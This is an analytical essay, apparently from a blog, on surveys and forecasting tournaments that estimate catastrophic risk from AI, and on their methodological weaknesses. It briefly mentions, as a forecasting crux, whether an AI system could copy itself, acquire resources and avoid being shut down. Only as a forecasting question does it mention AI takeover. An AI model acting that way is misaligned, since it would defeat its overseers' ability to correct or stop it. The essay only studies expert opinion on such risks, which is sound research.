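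Even a stable average would be hard to interpret. The software filled in each person's earlier answers, so keeping an estimate took less effort than changing it. Experts saw one another's comments as well as summaries written by an AI model, and a summary can make one side of an argument more prominent than the other. Of the 272 participants, 58 did not complete all three rounds, so the average could also have moved because the group answering had changed. Only comparing the same people's first and last answers would show the effect of the discussion.

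### Do five levels pull the answers upward?

People who have to divide 100 points among several boxes tend to start from an even split and then adjust too little. With five boxes, an even split gives catastrophe 20 points, close to the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. That could be a coincidence, but the possible size of the effect can be worked out roughly. Suppose every expert gives the even split a weight of *w* and their real belief, *b*, the remaining weight:

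*points for catastrophe = 20w + (1 − w)b*

The low answers limit how large *w* can be. Competitive dynamics got only 7 points in the mitigation scenario, so *w* can't be more than 7/20, or 0.35, even if the experts' real belief was zero. At that weight, a reported 10% would correspond to a real belief of about 4.6%, and the 12.8% for false information to 8.9%. The real belief behind the 21.5% would be no lower than 21.5%, because mixing a number with 20 can only move it towards 20.

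Some experts, however, ruled out the bottom of the scale. One gave "negligible" no points because AI had already caused losses of more than $10,000, as it surely has through most of the 24 risks. If an expert rules out the two lowest levels, an even split over the other three gives catastrophe 33 points. The same calculation then allows a weight of at most 0.21, so the 21.5% could correspond to a real belief of about 18%.

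This assumes the pull is equally strong for every expert and every risk, so the results are only a rough guide. They suggest the layout may have pushed several risks over 10% but had little effect on the highest figures. The count of 18 is therefore less reliable than the finding that experts worry most about dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference level for comparing risks, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it.

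Even with mitigations, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, which is another sign that experts gave catastrophe a few percentage points by default. One of the 24 was harm to AI systems themselves, which stayed above 5% even though none of the ten kinds of harm covers it and experts said they found it hard to rate.

A proper test would give a randomly chosen half of the experts a scale with different levels, for example one that splits "negligible" into three and merges "minor" with "substantial". If the layout has no effect, both halves should give catastrophe the same number of points. Saeri and colleagues offer a weaker check, saying that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". By that standard, a platform forecast of 2% would agree with an expert estimate of 20%.

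### How the choice of experts changes the answer

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

The closest question in Grace's 2023 survey was about extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, and the researchers' median answer was 5%. The leaders' median is five times as high, for a shorter period. The lowest answer among the 59 leaders was 5%, the same as the researchers' median.

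Part of the difference may be due to time, since AI improved a great deal between the two surveys. But selection alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose that AI researchers' chances of ending up in the safety community are proportional to their p(doom), so that someone at 20% is twice as likely to join as someone at 10%. The average p(doom) among those who join is then

*mean + variance / mean*

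On Grace's main extinction question, the mean was 16.2% and the standard deviation 23 points, which gives 16.2 + 529/16.2, or about 49%. That is higher than the leaders' actual mean of 34%, even though the calculation assumes that nobody changed their mind or learned anything new. A weaker tendency for worried people to join would be enough to explain the leaders' mean.

The choice of whom to invite probably narrowed the range of views further. One critic argued that the organisers had picked people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, and had then promoted essays by the central figures behind those ideas before the poll. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays, but accepted that a meeting about existential risk selects for people who take it seriously.

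The leaders may have joined the field because they were worried, or become more worried by studying the problem, and a single survey of those who stayed can't distinguish between these explanations. Some respondents also said they would not count it as disempowerment if humanity handed control to successors that shared its values. One respondent put the probability of extinction itself below 10%.

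The Delphi panel is somewhere between the leaders and ordinary AI researchers. Nearly all its members work on AI risk professionally, whereas only about a tenth of Grace's respondents called the subject a particular interest. But MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a broad panel, including risk managers from banks and other large companies, policymakers, and staff of government AI safety institutes. When all 272 members picked their top three concerns from the 24 risks, no more than 27% chose any one risk. Saeri and colleagues suspect that their experts are more worried than the wider field, partly because people could nominate themselves and partly because each person rated the risks they specialise in.

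The three headline figures measure different things in different groups:

| Study | Population | Question form | Threshold | Horizon | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers, mid-2024 | Open question about the one main worry | None set; the team sorted the answers | None | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 specialists in AI risk, late 2025 | 100 points over five levels of harm, for each of 24 risks | More than 1 million deaths, losses of $100 billion or more, or comparable harm | Five years, to 2030 | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
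| Survey of safety leaders | 59 people at an existential risk summit, February 2026 | Direct request for a probability | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | Median of 25% |

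## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Delphi study left open whether discussion changes experts' estimates of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute had already tested this directly in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought together 80 domain experts and 89 superforecasters from June to October 2022. The institute rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. By the end, neither group had changed the other's estimates much.

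### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

The tournament had 172 questions on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and other threats, some about the next few years and some about 2100. Over four stages, participants first forecast alone and then worked in teams, which eventually mixed experts with superforecasters. Each team wrote up the main arguments its members had made, and the organisers gave prizes for good ones.

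Organisers can reward accurate short-term forecasts once the outcome is known. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains that this doesn't work for existential risk, because feedback is slow and it is hard to find nearer events that can stand in for the distant one. The tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer. More accurate predictions of others' answers, called metapredictions, earned higher scores.

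The score depends only on the metaprediction, in the hope that people who reason well about an event will also know where other careful people end up. If you put extinction at 20% and expect the median superforecaster to say 0.5%, your score is the same whether you give 20%, 2% or 60% as your own forecast. The tournament gave people a reason to think hard about the question, but it did not reward the accuracy of their own p(doom).

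### The AI forecasts

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 experts on AI:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (10% threshold) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
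| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' figures for 2100 are six to eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Most of that difference comes from how likely each group thinks AI is to cause a catastrophe at all. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests that experts expect about a quarter of such catastrophes to end in extinction and superforecasters a little under a fifth. These fractions are rough, because the ratio of two medians is not the typical person's ratio, but the groups look much closer on whether a catastrophe would end in extinction than on whether one will happen.

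The two groups also disagreed less about priorities than about probabilities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. A low p(doom) therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether someone thinks AI risk deserves more work.

The results also depend on who counted as an expert, and 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, one of the calls for participants, appeared on that movement's forum and asked applicants for their views on existential risk. Excluding the experts who had attended a meetup would lower the median at most to the current 29th percentile, and only if they had all given the highest answers. The actual effect is probably much smaller. The 42% figure covers all 80 experts,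 so the share among the AI experts could be higher or lower.

### Why so few people moved

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that the lack of movement in forecasts would be puzzling if participants had weighed each piece of evidence and updated accordingly. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when a wrong forecast won't embarrass them soon. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

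Within both groups, people with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts in the top fifth had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. This pattern could arise even if sceptics are no better at forecasting AI risk, because people who assume that others think as they do will predict a sceptical crowd more accurately if they are sceptical themselves, whether or not they are right about AI. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

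Participants may have changed their views so little simply because the discussion was limited. One complained that engagement fell over the months, and another had noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning. The writer Scott Alexander doubted that even a clever newcomer could absorb the arguments about AI in a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried specialists

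The institute tested Alexander's explanation in April and May 2023, with fewer people and a single topic. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament. The other group consisted of 11 people whom the organisers expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. Because the organisers chose the groups for their opposing views, the gap between them is little evidence of how far apart experts and forecasters are in general.

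Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics read background material and questioned specialists, including one from DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start: median, mean | End: median, mean | Range at the end |
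|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10%, 0.54% | 0.12%, 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25%, 28.4% | 20%, 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell, so even the direction of their change depends on which average is used. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typo. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs.

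These are changes in the same people's estimates, which most of the surveys can't show. But three of the six, including one who had gone from 60% to 30%, said they changed their estimates because of how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk that spring, after the release of GPT-4. Another of the six had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover. The project defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a takeover that left a large, prosperous population alive would not count. That person's estimate could therefore fall even if they were no more hopeful about who would control the future.

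Experts on other subjects also resist changing their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed 29 scholars from 13 other adversarial collaborations about whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported that someone had, 24% reported no change and 41% said the answer was more complicated. The survey included only people who had finished a project, so it missed pairs who stopped working together before the end.

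### What they disagreed about

The two groups disagreed even though they mostly understood each other's arguments. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each group for the best arguments on both sides, the lists largely matched. Sceptics stressed that many things would have to go wrong in a short time for humanity to die out, and the concerned group could repeat this argument. One member of the concerned group argued the reverse, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' summary of their opponents' case left this out. The two arguments lead to very different starting points because each puts the burden of proof on the other side.

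The disagreement remained large when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, so it was not mainly about whether a few people would survive in remote places. The medians were 32% and 1%, which are proportionally closer than 20% and 0.12% but still very far apart.

The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the best of them. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

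Part of the reason is arithmetical. If *C* is the crux, a consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the two estimates they might hold later:

*P(catastrophe) = P(C) × P(catastrophe if C) + P(not C) × P(catastrophe if not C)*

A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and gives the crux a 20% chance of happening might go up to 3.37% if it happens and down to 0.41% if it doesn't, because the weighted average has to match the current forecast (0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 ≈ 1). Someone at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a one-in-ten chance that they will ever go above 1%. So even a sceptic who is open to evidence will expect to change their forecast very little, and only an event they consider unlikely can change it a lot.

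The remaining differences were about long-term expectations and method. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suspected special pleading unless the concerned group reasons this way about other subjects. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to rely on theory, because the historical record can't supply the evidence.

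### The first accuracy check

In September 2025 the institute published the first test of the tournament forecasts against events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. Both groups had underestimated AI. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

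| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. On average, the experts gave these four outcomes a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. They aren't independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts by only about 3 to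 1.

The experts may also have been less wrong about AI because they expected technology to advance faster. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, but the experts overestimated it by more. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

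Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Yet the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, which favors such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical participant, but still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

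### From 2025 to 2100

The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants was not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

This removes one reason for preferring either group's long-term forecasts, though it doesn't show that those forecasts are worthless. Skill at predicting hydrogen prices may have little to do with judging whether advanced AI will develop dangerous goals. Years without a disaster won't help much in choosing between the groups either. Someone who gave catastrophe by 2030 a 0.35% chance and someone who gave it 0.01% both expect to reach 2030 safely, and doing so will shift the odds between their views by about a third of one percent.

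The surprises about AI progress are more relevant, since a forecaster who expected slow progress should now expect powerful systems sooner. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who responded gave a median 0.225% chance of AI extinction by 2100, which rose to 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. On that assumption, the superforecasters' figure was still only a sixth of the experts', and the gap in percentage points was wider. The Olympiad result is good evidence that superforecasters misjudged the speed of AI progress, but most of their disagreement with the experts was about what happens after AGI arrives.

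The answers also don't show what participants think now, because participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute has since set up a panel that questions the same people repeatedly.

### Percentages and odds

The format in which people state small probabilities can greatly affect their answers. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percent, the median was 5%. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, researchers asked for answers in the form "1 in X", after showing people examples of rare events such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000). The median fell to about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

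In a world of eight billion people, a 5% chance of extinction corresponds to 400 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-15-million chance to about 530. Policymakers could justify almost any precaution against the higher risk but hardly any against the lower one.

The odds answer is not a reliable measure of what the respondents believed. The superforecasters' median for extinction from natural causes alone was 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000, which is some 650 times the public's answer for all causes together. The follow-up also changed both the format and the examples, and people may have started from the lightning example and moved to something that felt much rarer. An experiment that varied the format and the examples separately could show which change affected the answers.

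Researchers have long known that estimates of tiny probabilities are unstable. According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but overestimate their likelihood when asked to think about them, as they are in a survey about extinction. Figures below 1% are therefore best read as rough orders of magnitude. By the end of the collaboration, the sceptics' answers differed by a factor of 20,000, though their beliefs probably differed by far less.

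Experts are probably less affected, as the institute's employee suggested. The tournament offers some support for this, since the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 was 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000, so they were clearly willing to use small numbers when answering in percent. But they may have been influenced by other cues, such as the background material on AI risk, which listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%.

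A much weaker effect could still matter. If switching to odds lowered experts' answers by a factor of 75, one ten-thousandth of the factor in the public survey, their 3% for extinction by 2100 would become 0.04%, well below the superforecasters' figure. Nobody has shown that the effect on experts is that large, but the organisers of any expert survey could easily measure it by asking a random half of their respondents for odds and the other half for percentages.

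## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a study that could record changes in experts' views as they happen. Roughly once a month, for at least three years, the institute sends the same people five or six questions about AI, occasionally repeating an old one. It calls each round a wave, and Wave 10 closed in July 2026.

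So far the panel has produced one measurement of how the same people's views changed, on how important AI will be. The institute asked about catastrophe in a different wave, and there are no answers from an earlier round to compare them with.

### Who joined

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three waves. The experts are 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

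The team wanted experts whom a policymaker would consult. It drew names from lists of highly cited AI researchers, authors of top-rated conference papers, prominent economists, core contributors to leading AI models, technical staff at heavily funded AI companies and researchers at think tanks. It also invited everyone on *Time* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of influential people in AI, 12 of whom took part. Recruits could recommend colleagues, and the team asked each recruit to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which makes it harder for one school of thought to dominate the panel.

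Of the 4,013 people eventually on the lists, 280 (7%) completed a survey. Most of the other 59 experts presumably came through recommendations. The response rate was 11% for policy staff but only 3.5% for people in industry, who were the least likely to join and the most likely to have seen unreleased models. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of the original invitees but 8% of the respondents, while the share of people with ties to effective altruism rose from 14% to 28%.

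Murphy and colleagues correct for this by raking, a standard technique in opinion polling. They weight respondents so that the sample resembles the invitation list in age, gender, education, experience, employer and other characteristics. After raking, lab employees count for 16% of the sample and people with ties to effective altruism for 12%. The typical forecast didn't change, and the largest shift was about 0.4 standard deviations. This suggests that imbalances in the recorded characteristics had little effect on most forecasts. But raking assumes that people who joined think like similar people who didn't, for example that lab employees on the panel think like their colleagues who ignored the invitation.

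### Pay and scoring

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, or about $167 per survey, which is more than three times what AI Impacts paid in 2023. Superforecasters receive half as much, and members of the public receive $8. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spends 90 minutes.

The institute also gives prizes for well-argued explanations and for accuracy. The accuracy prizes use proper scoring rules, under which people get the best expected score by stating what they believe. In the simplest such rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event is 10% likely and says so has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.09. If they say 30% to raise the alarm, the expected penalty rises to 0.13.

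This works much less well for very small probabilities. The expected penalty for misstating a belief under this rule is the square of the misstatement, so someone who believes 0.1% and says 1% loses less than 0.0001, about 500 times less than the person who exaggerated from 10% to 30%. As in the tournament, the institute also can't score forecasts about 2100 in time to reward the forecasters.

Scoring also depends on strict resolution rules, which can have odd results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in Wave 9 the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because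 Anthropic had already released the models.

On questions with early results, the experts have tended to underestimate AI progress, as they did in the tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was only five problems out of 15, so it is limited evidence. But something similar happened the following spring. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 an AI system would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before that survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's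 Mythos.

### Who stayed

Dropout can cause composition change even in a panel. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between Waves 1 and 2 and by another 4% between Waves 2 and 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the number of respondents in each field, which we can compare with the full panel:

| Field | Completed any of Waves 1–3 | Completed Wave 2 | Share | Fall from Wave 2 to Wave 3 |
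|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 119 | 97 | 82% | 7.2% |
| Computer science | 76 | 63 | 83% | 4.7% |
| Industry | 76 | 57 | 75% | 5.3% |
| Economics | 68 | 60 | 88% | 1.7% |

In Wave 2, industry staff were the least likely to take part and economists the most likely, but differences this large would arise by chance almost one time in four, so there is no clear sign that any field was dropping out of the panel.

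The institute's posts on later waves don't give such totals, but the one on Wave 8 reports that 264 experts and superforecasters had completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8 as of spring 2026. That is 66% of the 399 who had completed any of the first three waves. Some of the 399 had missed Wave 1, so at least 66% of Wave 1 respondents were still answering. This is a good result for busy people after nine months of surveys.

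### What changed between Wave 1 and Wave 8

In summer 2025 the institute asked panelists how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. They answered on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by importance. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels, which gives an expected level for each person.

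The institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who responded both times:

| Matched respondents | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

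An increase of 0.20 is equivalent to every expert moving a fifth of their probability up by one level. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters, 74% ended within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. A survey with fresh samples would have shown the modest rise in the average, but not that about 70 people had made large moves in both directions. Some of those moves are probably noise from people who couldn't remember their earlier answer and gave a somewhat different one to a vague question.

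The averages are a better guide than counts of respondents' top choices, which can change a lot when beliefs have barely changed. Someone who puts 36% on Level 7 and 34% on Level 8 changes their top choice by moving two percentage points from one to the other. In the same data, the counts show a more dramatic shift than the averages. The share of experts who gave their highest probability to "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, and the most common choice among superforecasters moved from technology of the decade to technology of the century.

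The scale ranks technologies by how much they matter, so these changes don't measure changes in p(doom). A panelist could move from 8 to 9 because they now expect either cures for most diseases or a disaster. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts predicted that AI's overall effect on the US over the next 20 years would be somewhat or very positive.

### Why asking the same people helps

Suppose that *n* people answer in each of two rounds and that answers in each round have a standard deviation of *s*. If the rounds use separate samples, the variance of the change in the average is

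*2s² / n*

If the same people answer both times, and their two answers have a correlation of *r*, it is

*2s²(1 − r) / n*

Matching compares each person with their own earlier answer, so the stable differences between people drop out.

With *r* = 0.8, the variance for matched respondents is a fifth of what it is for separate samples, so 200 panelists measure a change as precisely as 1,000 new people in each round. If *s* is one level, the 95% margin of error on the change is about 0.09 levels for 200 matched respondents and 0.20 for two separate samples of 200. A rise of 0.20 levels would be clear in the panel but hard to distinguish from chance with separate samples.

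The institute's post gives neither a correlation nor a margin of error, but we can estimate both roughly. If individual changes follow a bell curve and 26% of them exceed one level, their standard deviation is about 0.9. The panel had 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 matched respondents were experts. The experts' rise is then about 0.20 ± 0.12, and the superforecasters' about 0.39 ± 0.23. Both increases are therefore very probably real, but it isn't certain that superforecasters moved more than experts. If *s* was about one level, the same figures suggest a correlation nearer 0.6 than 0.8. Matching respondents would then have improved precision as much as surveying two and a half times as many people, rather than five times as many. The advantage also shrinks over time, because answers three years apart will usually be less alike than answers nine months apart.

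Dropout is unlikely to have produced the rise. Of the original 339 experts, 204 (60%) stayed, and they moved up by an average of 0.20 levels. For the average change among all 339 to be zero, the missing 135 would have to have moved down by about 0.30 levels. That would be strange in a period when experts, superforecasters and the public all moved in the same direction. The experts who stayed also seem to have started from a typical position. Their Wave 1 average was 7.86, close to the average of roughly 7.8 for all experts in Wave 1, calculated from the shares that Murphy and colleagues report.

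### The costs of a standing panel

Taking part in a panel can change what people think, which survey researchers call panel conditioning. LEAP's experts read background material every month and explain their forecasts in writing, and they had written more than 460,000 words by the end of Wave 3. They can compare their answers with other participants' when the institute publishes results, and they will learn how accurate they were as questions resolve. All this probably makes them better forecasters, but it also makes them less like the thousands of experts who aren't on the panel.

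Part of the 0.20 rise may therefore come from taking part in LEAP rather than from developments in AI. The public sample offers some evidence against this, since its members answered the same surveys and moved by only 0.07, though they may have paid less attention. Putting the question to new experts from the same lists would be a more convincing test. If conditioning had no effect, newcomers in spring 2026 should have averaged about 8.06. An average near 7.86 would have suggested that participation caused most of the panel's rise.

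The list of experts will also become outdated. The institute chose its computer scientists by citations and conference papers up to early 2025, and many of its industry experts from the companies that led the field in 2024. AI research is growing fast, and by 2028 some of the experts a minister would most like to hear from will be people who were students when the panel began. Suppose that by then newcomers make up a quarter of the field and average 8.8 on the scale, while the panel's generation averages 8.2. The average for the whole field would be 8.35, but the panel's would be 8.2. The institute could add new experts each year, but it would have to report their answers separately, or the new members would shift the averages even if nobody had changed their mind.

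A smaller problem with repeating questions is that the background facts given with them can change. In Wave 3, the institute asked what share of American work hours would involve help from generative AI in 2030, and told panelists that the current figure was about 2%. The economists who produced that figure later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert's forecast of 18% is nine times the old figure but just over four times the new one. If the institute asks again and gives the revised figure, forecasts may rise because panelists are adjusting from a higher number.

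### What the panel says about catastrophe

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe at the 10% threshold, and had panelists answer separately for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers by then. In the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median experts' answers were:

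| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. Forecasters on both sides commented that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. A world with rapid progress probably differs in other ways too, such as how hard governments and companies were racing. The forecasts include the effects of those differences, so they don't imply that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four fifths.

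The panelists also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. In the rapid scenario, the median estimate was 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI in that scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

To get one overall figure from the table, a person has to decide how likely each scenario is. Someone who agrees with the medians for 2100, considers only these two scenarios and thinks rapid progress is 20% likely would put the overall risk at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If a year of surprising results raises that 20% to 60%, their overall risk rises to 6.8%, even though their view of the danger at each speed hasn't changed. Most surveys can't distinguish this kind of change from a change of mind about the danger itself. LEAP could distinguish them if the institute repeats the questions for each scenario.

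The same wave also produced a much larger number, which is easy to misreport because it covers much smaller events. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. A catastrophe at the 10% threshold would kill about 800 million people today, 16 million times the 50 deaths required here. Panelists thought the most likely causes of the smaller event were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. If such an event does happen by 2050, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035, which implies an overall chance of about 31% by then. The forecast is useful in itself because the panel's successors will be able to check it.

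Wave 9 estimates the risk of catastrophe at only one point in time, so it can't show a trend. Its estimate is lower than the 12% chance that AI experts in the tournament gave to an AI catastrophe by 2100, but the gap may not mean that experts have become less worried. The tournament had only about 30 AI experts, who were recruited differently and were not told how fast to assume AI would progress. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

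Wave 10, which closed on 7 July 2026 and seems to be the latest with published results, was about the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists forecasts of disease, life expectancy, growth and life satisfaction, but none of catastrophe. Under rapid progress, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100, compared with 85 under slow progress. This is consistent with a 10% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity in the same scenario, because a median describes the middle of the range of futures a person has in mind, and nine tenths of those futures contain no such catastrophe.

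When the institute asks about catastrophe again, it should be able to detect fairly small shifts. Answers to the main risk question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If 200 panelists answered in both rounds, with that same spread and a correlation of 0.8 between rounds, the margin of error on the change in the mean would be about 2 points. With two separate samples of 200, it would be about 4.5 points.

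### The 23% that was not a probability

The panel's first report seemed to give a probability for one of the scenarios, which could help readers who want to combine them. In the report, published on 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a "23% chance" that the world in 2030 would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. They contrasted this with the predictions of AI company leaders, most of whom expected human-level systems or better by then.

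Instead of asking for that probability, the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of what had happened. It chose this kind of question, called a metaprediction, because it can score the answers by counting panelists' choices, even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid.

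A forecast of a vote share is not the probability of the thing people are voting on. Let *p* be an expert's probability that progress will be rapid, *a* the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it is, and *b* the share who would choose it anyway if it isn't. The share the expert should expect is

*pa + (1 − p)b*

titotal, a pseudonymous blogger who explained the mistake in detail, gives an example that can be adapted here. An expert who puts rapid progress at 23%, and sets *a* at 90% and *b* at 20%, should expect a vote share of 36%. Working backwards from an answer of 23%, the same *a* and *b* imply that the expert puts rapid progress at only about 4%. An expert who thinks panelists will be slow to use the word, with *a* at 60% and *b* at 5%, would give the same 23% while believing that rapid progress is 33% likely. The vote share equals the probability only by coincidence or if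 the expert expects the panel to be unanimous and right.

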